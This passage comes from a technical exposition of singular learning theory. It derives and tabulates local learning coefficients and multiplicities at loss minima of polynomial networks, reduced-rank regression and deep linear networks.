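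In a milder case, Graziani found three separate families for one function, all with the pair (4, 1). Near every point in these families, K is comparable to a sum of eight squares in suitable coordinates, so the neighbourhoods of these points have the same shape.

### How small the ball has to be

Lau and colleagues require that no minimum in the ball be more degenerate than its centre. By semicontinuity, every sufficiently small ball meets this condition, but how small it must be depends on the centre.

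For the product loss K = x²y², the minimum at (δ, 0) with δ > 0 has multiplicity m = 1. A ball around it with radius greater than δ contains the origin, so its volume law has the origin's multiplicity, m = 2. For the analogous loss that vanishes on three lines through the origin, λ is also wrong, since a ball centred elsewhere on the lines that contains the origin gives 1/3 instead of the correct 1/2. Because δ can be arbitrarily small, no single radius gives the correct values at all minima.

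Estimating the coefficient in a small ball also requires a small tolerance ε. The square centred at (δ, 0) with sides of length δ excludes the origin. When ε is above 9δ⁴/16, every parameter in the square counts as nearly optimal, so the area of nearly optimal parameters does not depend on ε and the apparent exponent is 0. The area equals 2√ε·log 3, with the correct exponent of 1/2, only when ε is below δ⁴/16. For δ = 0.01, these limits are about 5.6 × 10⁻⁹ and 6.3 × 10⁻¹⁰. Any sampler that works at a fixed tolerance has the same problem.

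Any error from an oversized ball makes the measured λ too low, because, as *Almost Bayesian* (2025) notes, increasing the radius cannot increase λ. This applies to the exact volume law as ε goes to zero. At a fixed ε, a ball that is too small can also make the exponent look too low, as the square shows.

### The edge of the parameter space

At the edge of the parameter space, only the part of the ball that satisfies the constraints counts. Lin proves that restricting a neighbourhood this way can never make the pair more degenerate, since it only removes volume, and often the pair stays the same. For instance, Jin's worker model restricts q and c to between 0 and 1, which puts the line q = 0 on the edge. Half of the strip around the line remains, so λ is still 1/2.

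λ changes when the constraint removes nearly all of the most degenerate region, which is why Lin's two wedges give different exponents. For K = x²y⁴, the square of Lin's function, the value of 1/4 comes from the axis y = 0. The wedge 0 ≤ y ≤ x contains half of that axis, so λ stays at 1/4. The wedge 0 ≤ x ≤ y touches the axis only at the origin, so λ rises to 1/3.

Limits on the size of the weights can have this effect in a network. For the one-unit network with K = (ab − 1)², every point of the curve ab = 1 has λ = 1/2. If the weights must satisfy a² + b² ≤ 2, the allowed disc touches the curve only at (1, 1) and (−1, −1). Let v be the distance from one of these points along the edge of the disc, and p the distance inward from the edge. Near the point, K is comparable to (v² + p)², so the region where K < ε is about ε^(1/4) long and √ε wide. Its area is proportional to ε^(3/4), so λ rises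 from 1/2 to 3/4. If the limit on a² + b² is slightly above 2, the disc contains an arc of the curve around (1, 1), and λ returns to 1/2.

At an edge of the parameter space, λ can exceed d/2, its maximum at interior points. This can happen when the unconstrained optimum lies outside the permitted range, because K can then have a nonzero slope at the best permitted parameter. For K = x with x ≥ 0, the parameters with K ≤ ε form an interval of length ε, so λ = 1, whereas d/2 = 1/2. Jin proves that λ is at most d when the parameter space is convex, and K = x + y on the positive quadrant reaches this limit with λ = 2.

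The semicontinuity proof still works at the boundary of the parameter space if every ball includes only permitted parameters. The argument from symmetry may fail there, because a symmetry can move an interior point to the boundary, where part of its neighbourhood is missing. Graziani points out that rescaling makes this unavoidable in a bounded parameter space, because the rescaled copies of a solution extend to infinity, so some of them always lie on the boundary. To prove that λ has its typical value for a given function, Graziani therefore imposes a condition on every permitted parameter that computes the function, including those on the boundary.

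## When is the coefficient half the codimension?

The coefficient λ is half the codimension of the zero-loss set at every minimum where that set is smooth and K grows quadratically in each direction that leaves it. Such a minimum is called a Morse–Bott point. We can recognise one from the Hessian of K (its matrix of second derivatives) and the dimension of the set, without resolving any singularities.

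### Coordinates at a Morse–Bott point

Suppose the zero-loss set is smooth near w and has codimension c there. We can then choose analytic coordinates x₁, …, x_c and y₁, …, y_(d−c), centred at w, so that the set is x = 0. K and all its first derivatives vanish on the set, because each of its points is a minimum. Taylor's theorem in x therefore gives

K = Σ A_ij(x, y) x_i x_j,

where A is a symmetric matrix with analytic entries. At w, A is half the Hessian of K in the x directions. The remaining entries of the Hessian are zero, because the gradient of K stays zero as we move along the set. So A has the same rank at w as the full Hessian.

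Since K is never negative, A has no negative eigenvalues at w. If its rank is c, all its eigenvalues are positive there, and they stay positive nearby. A then has an analytic square root, and the vector A^(1/2)x can replace x as a set of coordinates. In these new coordinates,

K = x₁² + … + x_c²,

so the sum rule gives λ = c/2 and m = 1.

A point w is Morse–Bott if the zero-loss set is smooth at w and the rank of the Hessian equals the codimension. For example, Kurumadani (2024), in *Real Log Canonical Thresholds at Non-singular Points*, considers a model with two outcomes whose log-odds are ab, up to a shift of the parameters. If the true log-odds are 1, the minima again form the smooth curve ab = 1. The Hessian at a point of the curve is about 0.197 times the matrix with rows (b², 1) and (1, a²). Its determinant is zero because ab = 1, so its rank is 1, which is also the codimension. Every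 point of the curve is therefore Morse–Bott with λ = 1/2, which agrees with the earlier change of coordinates.

Using the codimension instead of the parameter count can matter in practice. Lin analyses a table of 132 schizophrenic patients, classified by recovery time and by how often relatives visited. The model has nine parameters, but the probability tables it can produce form a seven-dimensional set. At the best-fitting table, λ is 7/2 rather than 9/2. The log marginal likelihood, which is the log of the data's average probability under the prior, is roughly the maximum log-likelihood minus λ log N for N observations. This approximation gives −280.8 with λ = 9/2 and −275.9 with λ = 7/2, while the exact value is −273.2.

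### Bounds at any minimum

Let r be the rank of the Hessian at an arbitrary minimum w. Analytic coordinates exist in which

K = x₁² + … + x_r² + g(z₁, …, z_(d−r)).

To find them, we choose r directions, with coordinates x, in which K curves upward. For each value of the other coordinates z, we move the origin of x to the lowest point of K in those directions and let g(z) be the value of K there. We then take a matrix square root as before. The function g is never negative. It has no quadratic terms, because they would raise the rank of the Hessian, and therefore no cubic terms, because the lowest-order terms of a nonnegative function have even order.

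By the sum rule, λ(w) is r/2 plus the coefficient of g. If g is identically zero, it contributes nothing and w is a Morse–Bott point. Otherwise it contributes a positive amount. Near the minimum g is at most a constant multiple of |z|⁴, which has coefficient (d − r)/4, so

r/2 ≤ λ ≤ r/2 + (d − r)/4 = (d + r)/4.

Lin uses Newton polyhedra to prove the upper bound for any K comparable to a sum of squared analytic functions. In that case r is also the rank of the Jacobian, the matrix of first derivatives of those functions.

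The lower bound is exact only at Morse–Bott points. In *Singular Learning and Occam's Razor in Deep Monomial Networks*, Kohn, Marchetti and colleagues (2026) equate λ with half the rank of the Jacobian, assuming that the quadratic approximation of K is exact. This assumption removes g. Without it, half the rank can be less than λ. At the crossing of the product loss, for example, the rank is 0 but λ is 1/2.

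With the decomposition, we also only need to check that the rank equals the codimension, because smoothness then follows. If the zero-loss set has dimension d − r at w, then g vanishes on an open set, and since g is analytic, it is zero everywhere nearby.

Another upper bound is λ(w) ≤ c/2, where c is the codimension of the zero-loss set at w, measured along its highest-dimensional piece there. Arbitrarily close to w there are smooth points of codimension c. Near such a point w′, the formula K = Σ A_ij x_i x_j bounds K by a constant multiple of x₁² + … + x_c², so λ(w′) ≤ c/2. By semicontinuity, λ(w) ≤ λ(w′) ≤ c/2. Kurumadani credits this bound to Watanabe's 2009 book.

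Neither upper bound is always the better one, as these examples at the origin show.

| Loss K | d | r | c | r/2 | (d + r)/4 | c/2 | λ | m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x² + y², with z free | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 5/4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x² + y⁴ | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1/2 | 3/4 | 1 | 3/4 | 1 |
| y⁴, with z free | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1 |
| x²y² | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2 |
| y²(y² + z²) | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2 |
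| (xy(x + y))² | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1 |

Three of the six rows in the table have λ = c/2, but only the first loss is Morse–Bott at the origin. So a coefficient of half the codimension does not prove that a point is Morse–Bott. The pair (c/2, 1) does not prove it either, because in the test model with two questions and two respondents, the origin has codimension 2 and the pair (1, 1), but K has no quadratic part there.

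### Smooth sets with slower growth

If K = x² + y⁴ and a third parameter z is free, the minima form a smooth line of codimension 2. K grows only like a fourth power in the y direction, so λ is 3/4 at every point of the line, which is less than half the codimension, 1. Kurumadani finds a loss comparable to this one in a mixture of two binomial distributions.

Kurumadani calls a model semi-regular at a minimum if the Fisher information matrix has positive rank there. This rank is the same r as before, because the Fisher matrix and the Hessian of K are equal when the model can reproduce the truth. For many such minima, Kurumadani derived a formula for λ that requires no blow-up, first for isolated minima and then for smooth sets of minima.

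Move the minimum to the origin and divide the parameters into θ₁, …, θ_(d₁), which lead away from the zero-loss set, and τ, which runs along it. Let f be the log-likelihood ratio, the logarithm of the true probability of an observation divided by the model's probability. K is the average of f over the true distribution. The formula has four conditions:

1. The model equals the truth when θ = 0, for every τ near zero.
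2. At the minimum, the derivatives of f with respect to θ₁, …, θ_r are linearly independent as functions of the observation.
3. At θ = 0, all derivatives of f in the remaining θ coordinates alone vanish below order k, for every τ near zero, and k is the largest number for which this is true.
4. At the minimum, for every nonzero value of those remaining coordinates, the order-k term of f is linearly independent of the r derivatives in condition 2.

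Then

λ = ½ (r + (d₁ − r)/k), and m = 1.

To see why, let u be the first r coordinates and v the other d₁ − r. Kurumadani shows that the leading part of K is half the average of (linear term in u + order-k term in v)². By conditions 2 and 4, this average is zero only when u and v are both zero. Multiplying u by t^k and v by t multiplies the average by t^(2k), so K is comparable to |u|² + |v|^(2k). The two parts have coefficients r/2 and (d₁ − r)/(2k), and by the sum rule, the coefficient of K is their sum. This comparison also shows that the zero-loss set near the minimum is exactly θ = 0, so d₁ is its codimension.

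Kurumadani notes that if 2λ is read as an effective number of parameters, each of the r independent directions counts as one parameter and each slower direction as 1/k. A Morse–Bott point has no slower directions, so the formula for λ reduces to d₁/2.

The conditions depend on the choice of coordinates, so it is easy to apply the formula wrongly. Suppose a model predicts two numbers, x − y² and y³, with Gaussian noise, and both true values are zero. In the coordinates x and y, condition 4 fails because the second-order term in y changes only the first prediction, as x does. If we applied the formula anyway, we would take k = 2, since the first derivative of f in y vanishes and the second does not, and get the wrong value, λ = 3/4. If we replace x with the coordinate u = x − y², K is a multiple of u² + y⁶, so k = 3 and the formula gives the correct value, ½(1 + 1/3) = 2/3.

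Condition 3 has to hold along the whole set near the minimum, not just at the minimum itself. The loss y²(y² + z²) comes from predictions y² and yz, and its minima form the smooth line y = 0. At the origin, the first derivatives of both predictions in y vanish, so checking only that point would suggest k = 2 and λ = 1/4. At every other point of the line, yz changes at first order in y, so the point is Morse–Bott with λ = 1/2. The origin also has λ = 1/2, but its multiplicity is 2 instead of 1.

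### Full rank in polynomial networks

A network whose activations are powers computes polynomials, and its weights determine their coefficients. With Gaussian noise, K is a multiple of the squared distance between these coefficients and the true ones. Here r is the rank of the Jacobian of the map from weights to functions. Let n be this Jacobian's maximum rank, which is also the dimension of the set of functions the network can compute.

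Graziani proves that λ = n/2 and m = 1 for a true function if the Jacobian has rank n at every permitted parameter that computes it, and at least one such parameter is in the interior. The proof uses the constant rank theorem to choose coordinates for the weights and the functions near each of these parameters, so that the map sends (x₁, …, x_d) to (x₁, …, x_n, 0, …, 0). The interior parameters are therefore Morse–Bott points of codimension n, and those on the boundary cannot be more degenerate.

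The functions that fail the rank condition lie in a set of lower dimension, so λ = n/2 for almost every function the network can compute. A similar result holds in factor analysis, which explains correlations between observed variables using a smaller number of hidden factors. With six observed variables and two factors there are 18 parameters, but rotating the factors doesn't change the distribution, which leaves 17 dimensions. According to *Singular Learning Theory for Factor Analysis*, λ = 17/2 at every minimum for a typical true distribution with two factors. The lowest λ is 29/4 for a typical true distribution with one factor, and 6 for one with no factors. These simpler distributions are rare among those the model can produce, but they are the relevant case when a model is larger than necessary.

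The rank condition does not require the set of functions to be smooth at the true function. In the architectures where researchers had previously worked out all the singular points of this set, those points were functions that a smaller network could also compute. Graziani (2026), in *Exceptional Singularities in Polynomial Neural Networks*, constructs singular points of another kind. The smallest example is the function with three families of parameters described earlier. The network has two inputs, two outputs and two hidden layers of two units each, with squared activations, and the function is

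((x² + y²)², (x² − y²)²).

The identity (x² + y²)² = (x² − y²)² + (2xy)² explains why several families of weights compute the same two outputs. The second hidden layer can square any two of the three expressions x² + y², x² − y² and 2xy, because the output layer can recover both outputs from any two of these squares. To compute x² + y² and x² − y², the first layer squares x and y. To compute x² + y² and 2xy, it squares x + y and x − y. To compute x² − y² and 2xy, it would have to square x + iy and x − iy, so only two of the three families exist in a network with real weights.

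Each family produces its own smooth sheet of functions. Where two sheets meet, their tangent directions together span at least nine dimensions, but the whole set has only eight, so the set is singular there. The Jacobian still has rank 8 at every parameter that computes this function, which is why these parameters all have the typical pair (4, 1).

### What a rank drop does

The coefficient does fall when the Jacobian loses rank. Graziani proves this for full parameters. At a full parameter, Graziani requires every weight matrix to have the highest rank its shape allows, every hidden unit to have nonzero incoming and outgoing weights, and no two units in a layer to have proportional incoming weights. Suppose that rescaling hidden units accounts for all the free directions at a typical parameter, so that n is the number of weights minus the number of independent rescalings. If a full parameter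 in the interior has rank r < n, then

λ ≤ (n + r)/4 < n/2.

This is the earlier upper bound without the rescaling directions. They contribute nothing to λ, because near a full parameter we can choose coordinates in which K does not depend on them. Losing even one unit of rank therefore lowers λ by at least 1/4.

It is less clear how often this happens at full parameters. All the singular functions of the new kind that Graziani found come from separate families that meet, as in the example above. Kohn and colleagues rule out rank drops at full parameters for networks whose activation is a sufficiently high power. In these networks, the Jacobian loses rank exactly when some hidden unit is inactive or duplicates another. With L layers of weights and at most D units in any layer after the input, the power has to exceed 9(D(D − 1))^(L−1). For three layers of weights, this threshold is 36 when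 D = 2 and 72,900 when D = 10, far above the power of 2 in the example.

The single hidden unit discussed earlier, with output b·a^k·x^k and k ≥ 2, is an example of a rank drop. Its function is determined by ba^k, so the Jacobian with respect to (a, b) is the row (kba^(k−1), a^k), which has rank 1 if a is nonzero and rank 0 if a = 0.

| Minima | Rank | Codimension | λ | m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ba^k = t, for a true value t ≠ 0 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
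| b = 0 and a ≠ 0, for the true value 0 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| a = 0 and b ≠ 0, for the true value 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/(2k) | 1 |
| a = b = 0, for the true value 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/(2k) | 1 |

Every minimum with a ≠ 0 is a Morse–Bott point, and λ is below half the codimension exactly where the rank drops.

Graziani's bound for full parameters does not cover the line a = 0, where the unit's incoming weight is zero, but the same argument works there when b is nonzero. If we replace the coordinate a with a|b|^(1/k), K no longer depends on b. This leaves one parameter and rank 0, so λ ≤ 1/4. The bound is exact for squared activations (k = 2) but exceeds λ when k is larger.

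As Graziani points out, the functions this network can compute form a straight line, which is smooth at the zero function. The drop in λ therefore comes entirely from how the weights map to functions.

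## How does the coefficient vary in reduced-rank regression?

In reduced-rank regression, λ can differ between minima that compute the same function, because it depends on the ranks of the two weight matrices as well as on the rank of their product. The model is a linear network with d₀ inputs, H hidden units and d₂ outputs. It predicts

y = A₂A₁x + Gaussian noise,

where A₁ is an H×d₀ matrix and A₂ is a d₂×H matrix. In practice H is often smaller than d₀ and d₂, which limits the rank of A₂A₁ and gives the model its name. The lowest λ for any widths and any true function comes from Aoyagi and Watanabe (2005), in *Stochastic Complexities of Reduced Rank Regression in Bayesian Estimation*. To get the value at every other minimum, we can split off the directions in which K is quadratic and apply their result to what remains.

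### Minima with different ranks

Let the true function be Bx, where the matrix B has rank r, and write S = A₂A₁ − B. With noise of variance 1, K is half the average of |Sx|². If no nonzero linear combination of the inputs is always zero, K is comparable to the sum of the squared entries of S, so the minima are the pairs (A₁, A₂) with A₂A₁ = B.

Let a be the rank of A₁ and b the rank of A₂. These ranks can vary even though B is fixed. For example, if B is the 2×2 zero matrix, we can set A₂ = 0 and choose any invertible A₁. We can also give both factors rank 1, provided that A₂ maps the image of A₁ to zero.

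In a suitable basis, the H dimensions of the hidden layer fall into four groups:

- r dimensions carry the true function from the input to the output.
- A₁ reaches a − r more dimensions, which A₂ sends to zero.
- A₂ would pass on b − r more dimensions, but A₁ does not reach them.
- The remaining H − a − b + r dimensions have no connection to either side.

The last number cannot be negative, so a + b is at most H + r.

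The pair affects λ and m only through a, b and r. This is because the changes of basis that Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi study can turn any pair into any other with the same a, b and r, and they leave B fixed if both pairs have the product B.

### Splitting off the quadratic directions

We want coordinates in which K is comparable to a sum of squares plus a simpler loss. Like Graziani, we use the fact that λ and m depend only on the ideal generated by the entries of S, meaning the set of all their combinations with analytic coefficients. We can therefore subtract multiples of some entries from others without changing λ or m.

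1. Choose bases in which A₁ has an a×a identity block in its top left corner and zeros elsewhere. For nearby matrices this block becomes some invertible matrix P. A change of hidden basis removes the entries below P, so that A₁ has the rows (P, Q) and (0, R), while A₂ splits into two sets of columns, U and V.
2. The first a columns of S are UP − U*, where U* is the value of U at the minimum. Because P is invertible, these a·d₂ entries can replace the entries of U as coordinates.
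3. After we subtract multiples of those entries, the other d₀ − a columns of S become U*P⁻¹Q + VR. U* has rank r, so in r of the output rows the entries of P⁻¹Q appear on their own, and we can use these rows of S as r(d₀ − a) further coordinates.
4. In b − r other output rows, V contains an invertible block. The entries of S there can replace b − r rows of R, which gives (b − r)(d₀ − a) more coordinates.
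5. In the last d₂ − b output rows, only a product C₂C₁ is left. C₂ has size (d₂ − b)×(H − a − b + r) and C₁ has size (H − a − b + r)×(d₀ − a). Their entries are independent coordinates that all equal zero at the minimum.

Steps 2 to 4 produce a·d₂ + b·d₀ − ab coordinates, each of which enters K as a square. Let λ₀(p, h, q) be the coefficient at the origin of |C₂C₁|² when C₂ has size p×h and C₁ has size h×q. By the sum rule,

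λ(A₁, A₂) = ½(a·d₂ + b·d₀ − ab) + λ₀(d₂ − b, H − a − b + r, d₀ − a),

and m is the multiplicity of the leftover product C₂C₁. If any of its three sizes is zero, there is no leftover product, so λ₀ = 0 and m = 1. The pair is then a Morse–Bott point. At every minimum, the first term is half the rank of the Hessian.

Kurumadani directly computed the case of one input, two hidden units, two outputs and a true function of rank 1, and found λ = 1 and m = 1 at every minimum. The formula agrees, since A₁ has a single column, so a = 1 and the first term is ½(2 + b − b) = 1 whether A₂ has rank 1 or 2. The leftover product has no columns, so it adds nothing to λ.

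### The value at the origin of a zero product

To find λ₀(p, h, q), we blow up the point C₁ = 0 by setting C₁ = tĈ, where one entry of Ĉ is 1. The loss becomes t²|C₂Ĉ|², and the volume element gains the factor |t|^(hq−1). The monomial rule applied to t gives the candidate hq/2 for λ₀.

The factor |C₂Ĉ|² does not involve t. Above the origin, C₂ is zero and Ĉ is a nonzero matrix, and by semicontinuity the most degenerate case is the one where Ĉ has rank 1. Fixing one entry of Ĉ at 1 only removes its overall scale, which doesn't affect λ. The local formula with a = 1 and b = r = 0 therefore gives this factor's coefficient, p/2 + λ₀(p, h − 1, q − 1). By the product rule,

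λ₀(p, h, q) = min{ hq/2, p/2 + λ₀(p, h − 1, q − 1) },

and the multiplicities add if the two candidates are equal.

The simplest case, λ₀(1, 1, 1), is the product loss again. Both candidates are 1/2, so m = 2. For 2×2 matrices we first need λ₀(2, 1, 1) = min{1/2, 1} = 1/2. Then λ₀(2, 2, 2) = min{2, 1 + 1/2} = 3/2, with m = 1. For 3×3 matrices, λ₀(3, 1, 1) = 1/2 and λ₀(3, 2, 2) = min{2, 3/2 + 1/2} = 2. The candidates tie here, so m = 2. Then λ₀(3, 3, 3) = min{9/2, 3/2 + 2} = 7/2, again with m = 2.

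Applying the rule repeatedly gives

λ₀(p, h, q) = min over s of ½[sp + (h − s)(q − s)],

where s runs from 0 to the smaller of h and q. The multiplicity is the number of values of s that attain the minimum.

### The Aoyagi–Watanabe formula

For a true function of rank r, λ is lowest when both factors also have rank r, since any other pair with the same product has such pairs as limits of its orbit. Setting a = b = r in the local formula gives

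lowest λ = ½r(d₀ + d₂ − r) + λ₀(d₂ − r, H − r, d₀ − r).

*Blow-up Algorithm for Sum-of-Products Polynomials and Real Log Canonical Thresholds* (Hirose, 2023) uses this form of the Aoyagi–Watanabe result, with λ₀ written as a minimum over s. The expression sp + (h − s)(q − s), where p = d₂ − r, h = H − r and q = d₀ − r, is quadratic in s and is smallest at s = (h + q − p)/2. If this value lies between 0 and the smaller of h and q, it is either a whole number, which attains the minimum, or halfway between two whole numbers that tie. Otherwise, the nearest end of the range gives the minimum. This produces the four cases of the formula.

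| Case | λ₀(p, h, q) | m |
|---|---|---|
| No size exceeds the sum of the other two | (2ph + 2hq + 2pq − p² − h² − q²)/8, plus 1/8 if p + h + q is odd | 1 if p + h + q is even, 2 if odd |
| p > h + q | hq/2 | 1 |
| q > p + h | ph/2 | 1 |
| h > p + q | pq/2 | 1 |

In the last case, the lowest λ simplifies to d₀d₂/2, which does not depend on H or r, so extra hidden units add parameters without raising it. For example, with two inputs, two outputs and a zero true function, the lowest λ is 1, 3/2, 2 and 2 for H = 1, 2, 3 and 4, while half the number of parameters is 2, 4, 6 and 8. The corresponding multiplicities are 2, 1, 2 and 1.

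*Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory* gives a rule for λ and m that covers any number of layers and reduces to these cases for two layers. The paper also shows that adding biases raises λ by d₂/2 and leaves m unchanged, because the output bias absorbs the effect of the hidden bias and adds d₂ squared terms to K.

### Two-by-two matrices

With two inputs, two hidden units and two outputs, the local formula gives the following values. The column of squares lists a·d₂ + b·d₀ − ab.

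| Rank r of the truth | Ranks (a, b) | Squares | λ₀ of the leftover product | λ | m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | 0 | 3/2 | 3/2 | 1 |
| 0 | (1, 0) or (0, 1) | 2 | 1/2 | 3/2 | 1 |
| 0 | (1, 1) | 3 | none | 3/2 | 1 |
| 0 | (2, 0) or (0, 2) | 4 | none | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | (1, 1) | 3 | 1/2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | (2, 1) or (1, 2) | 4 | none | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | (2, 2) | 4 | none | 2 | 1 |

When the true function is zero and both factors are 2×2, λ is 2 at minima where one factor is invertible and 3/2 at all others. For example, if A₂ = 0 and A₁ is diagonal with entries 1 and t, the network computes the zero function for every t. When t ≠ 0, A₁ is invertible, so all four entries of A₂ have to be small for the loss to stay near its minimum, and λ = 2. At t = 0, A₁ loses rank and λ drops to 3/2.

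For a true function of rank 1, λ is 2 at every minimum and only m changes. Where both factors have rank 1 (a = b = 1), K is comparable to x₁² + x₂² + x₃² + u²v², so λ = 3/2 + 1/2 = 2 and m = 2. Where one factor has rank 2, either u or v is nonzero, so the point (u, v) is away from the crossing of the lines u = 0 and v = 0, and m is 1.

The table also shows why the Newton polygon method needs care in this model. Hirose extends the method's upper bound to any number of variables. If we apply the extension to the zero true function at the origin, the bound is half of h times the smaller of p and q, so it equals 2 for 2×2 matrices, whereas λ is 3/2. It misses the most degenerate pairs, where both factors have rank 1, because no coordinate plane in these coordinates contains all of them. With five inputs and five outputs, Hirose found that the bound is exact for two and three hidden units but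 too high from four onwards. (A different upper bound for three-layer networks, from Kurumadani (2026), in *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks*, is also not sharp for some cases of reduced-rank regression.)

### Which components pass through the point

The pattern in the table comes from the components of the zero-loss set. When the true function is zero, each component consists of the pairs with A₂A₁ = 0 whose ranks are at most some limits s for A₁ and t for A₂. For square n×n matrices, there is one component for every way of writing n as s + t. At a typical point of such a component, a = s and b = t, so there is no leftover product and the codimension is the number of squares,

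c = sn + tn − st = n² − st.

For 2×2 matrices, the components where A₁ = 0 and where A₂ = 0 have codimension 4, and the component where both ranks are at most 1 has codimension 3. Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi list the same three components. If one factor is invertible, the pair (A₁, A₂) lies only on a component of codimension 4. Every other pair lies on the component of codimension 3, which gives λ = 3/2.

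A minimum with ranks a and b lies on every component with s ≥ a and t ≥ b. Its λ is half the smallest codimension among these components, and its m is the number of them with that codimension. *From Global to Local* (2025) states the rule for λ for networks whose layers all have the same width, including networks with more than two layers. In the two-layer case, the rules for λ and m both follow from the local formula, because the components of the leftover product correspond to the components that contain the minimum.

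For 3×3 matrices and a zero true function, the set of minima has four components. The two where one factor is zero have codimension 9, and the two where one factor has rank at most 2 and the other has rank at most 1 have codimension 7.

| Ranks (a, b) | Squares | λ₀ of the leftover product | Components of codimension 7 through the pair | λ | m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 7/2 | 2 | 7/2 | 2 |
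| (1, 0) or (0, 1) | 3 | 2 | 2 | 7/2 | 2 |
| (1, 1) | 5 | 1 | 2 | 7/2 | 2 |
| (2, 0) or (0, 2) | 6 | 1/2 | 1 | 7/2 | 1 |
| (2, 1) or (1, 2) | 7 | none | 1 | 7/2 | 1 |
| (3, 0) or (0, 3) | 9 | none | 0 | 9/2 | 1 |

The origin therefore has the same pair, (7/2, 2), as every minimum at which both ranks are at most 1. These minima are equally degenerate even though their Hessian ranks vary from 0 to 5.

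For larger square matrices and a zero true function, λ depends only on k, the larger of the two factors' ranks. If k is at most n/2, rounded up, λ has its lowest value, which is 3n²/8 for even n and (3n² + 1)/8 for odd n. For larger k, λ = ½(n² − k(n − k)). For 4×4 matrices, λ is therefore 6 for k up to 2, 13/2 for k = 3 and 8 for k = 4. λ is highest when one factor is invertible, where it equals n²/2, so the lowest value is about three quarters of the highest at any width.

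λ is never below half the codimension of the zero-loss set at the point, even where components cross. Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi describe linear networks as "mildly singular" because they attain this general upper bound.

### The rank of the truth and the ranks of the factors

In the local formula, a true function of rank r contributes ½r(d₀ + d₂ − r) to λ at every minimum, because it uses r dimensions in each layer. The rest of λ is the coefficient of a smaller network with widths d₀ − r, H − r and d₂ − r and a zero true function, evaluated where its factors have ranks a − r and b − r. So λ varies between minima only through these excess ranks.

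For 2×2 matrices and a true function of rank 1, the fixed contribution is 3/2 and the smaller network has one unit per layer. That network's loss is the product loss, so only m varied in the table.

For 3×3 matrices, the possible values are as follows.

| Rank r of the truth | Fixed contribution | Lowest λ, with its m | Highest λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 7/2, m = 2 | 9/2 |
| 1 | 5/2 | 4, m = 1 | 9/2 |
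| 2 | 4 | 9/2, m = 2 | 9/2 |
| 3 | 9/2 | 9/2, m = 1 | 9/2 |

The highest value is 9/2 in every row. If A₁ is invertible, the entries of A₂A₁ can replace those of A₂ as coordinates, so K is comparable to a sum of nine squares whatever the true function is. Raising the rank of the true function only raises the lowest value, because it leaves fewer hidden dimensions in which the factors can lose rank. A coefficient of 9/2 is therefore compatible with a true function of any rank from 0 to 3.

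The dependence on r complicates the use of λ as a complexity penalty. *A Bayesian information criterion for singular models* (2013) notes that a statistician choosing H needs the learning coefficient, which depends on the rank they are trying to determine. With three inputs, five outputs and H = 3, for example, the learning coefficient is 9/2, 11/2, 13/2 or 15/2 for a true rank of 0, 1, 2 or 3, whereas half the number of parameters is 12 in every case.

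## Which minima of a deep linear network are the most degenerate?

A deep linear network multiplies its input by a chain of matrices. A minimum is at least as degenerate as any other if every partial product of the chain has the lowest rank that the true function allows. Its λ is half the codimension of the largest components of the zero-loss set, and every other minimum on those components has the same λ. In a two-layer network, the ranks of the two matrices and of their product identify a minimum up to a change of basis. With more layers, we also need the ranks of the partial products.

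### Rank patterns

Let A₁, …, A_L be the weight matrices, where A_i maps layer i − 1 to layer i, and let d_i be the width of layer i. The network computes A_L···A₁x, and the true function is Bx, where B has rank r. For i < j, let r_ij be the rank of the product A_j···A_(i+1), which maps layer i to layer j. Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi call the table of these ranks, with the widths on its diagonal, the rank pattern. At every minimum, its corner entry r_0L equals r.

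For example, let A₁ = A₂ = diag(1, 0) and A₃ = diag(0, 1). The first two matrices keep only the first coordinate and the third discards it, so the network computes zero. Its rank pattern is as follows.

| | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From layer 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| From layer 1 | | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| From layer 2 | | | 2 | 1 |
| From layer 3 | | | | 2 |

Two parameters with the same pattern differ only by a change of basis in each layer. This follows from a theorem Peter Gabriel proved in 1972. For any chain of matrices, we can choose bases so that each matrix sends every basis vector either to zero or to a basis vector of the next layer, and no two go to the same basis vector. Following a basis vector from layer to layer traces a strand, which starts in some layer i and ends in some layer j. In the example, one strand runs from layer 0 to layer 2 and another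 from layer 2 to layer 3, while layers 0, 1 and 3 each contain one strand that starts and ends in that layer.

The rank r_ij is the number of strands that pass through both layer i and layer j. We can therefore recover the number n_ij of strands that start exactly in layer i and end exactly in layer j:

n_ij = r_ij − r_(i−1,j) − r_(i,j+1) + r_(i−1,j+1),

where ranks that refer to layers outside the network count as zero. For instance, n₁₁ = 2 − 1 − 1 + 1 = 1 in the example. The table of these numbers is called a Kostant partition. It contains the same information as the rank pattern, and two parameters with the same strands become identical in suitable bases.

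As with two layers, such changes of basis do not affect λ or m when both parameters compute Bx, so the pattern determines both λ and m.

### Which components pass through a minimum

Ranks can fall in a limit but cannot rise, so if parameters with pattern S converge to a parameter with pattern R, every entry of R is at most the corresponding entry of S. We write this as R ≤ S. Abeasis and Del Fra proved the converse in 1980, showing that if R ≤ S, every parameter with pattern R is a limit of parameters with pattern S.

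Each component of the zero-loss set therefore belongs to a maximal pattern, one that we cannot increase without raising the corner entry above r. A minimum lies on the component exactly when its own pattern is at or below that maximal pattern. (One corollary in Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi has "minimal" here, but the theorem it relies on requires "maximal".)

To compute the codimension, we count the ordered pairs of strands in which the second starts after the first starts, ends after the first ends, and starts no later than one layer after the first ends. Each such pair gives one direction in which a small change to the weights joins the first strand to the second and raises a rank. The codimension of the zero-loss set near a typical point of the component is this count plus r(d₀ + d_L − r), the number of conditions needed to fix B once its rank is r.

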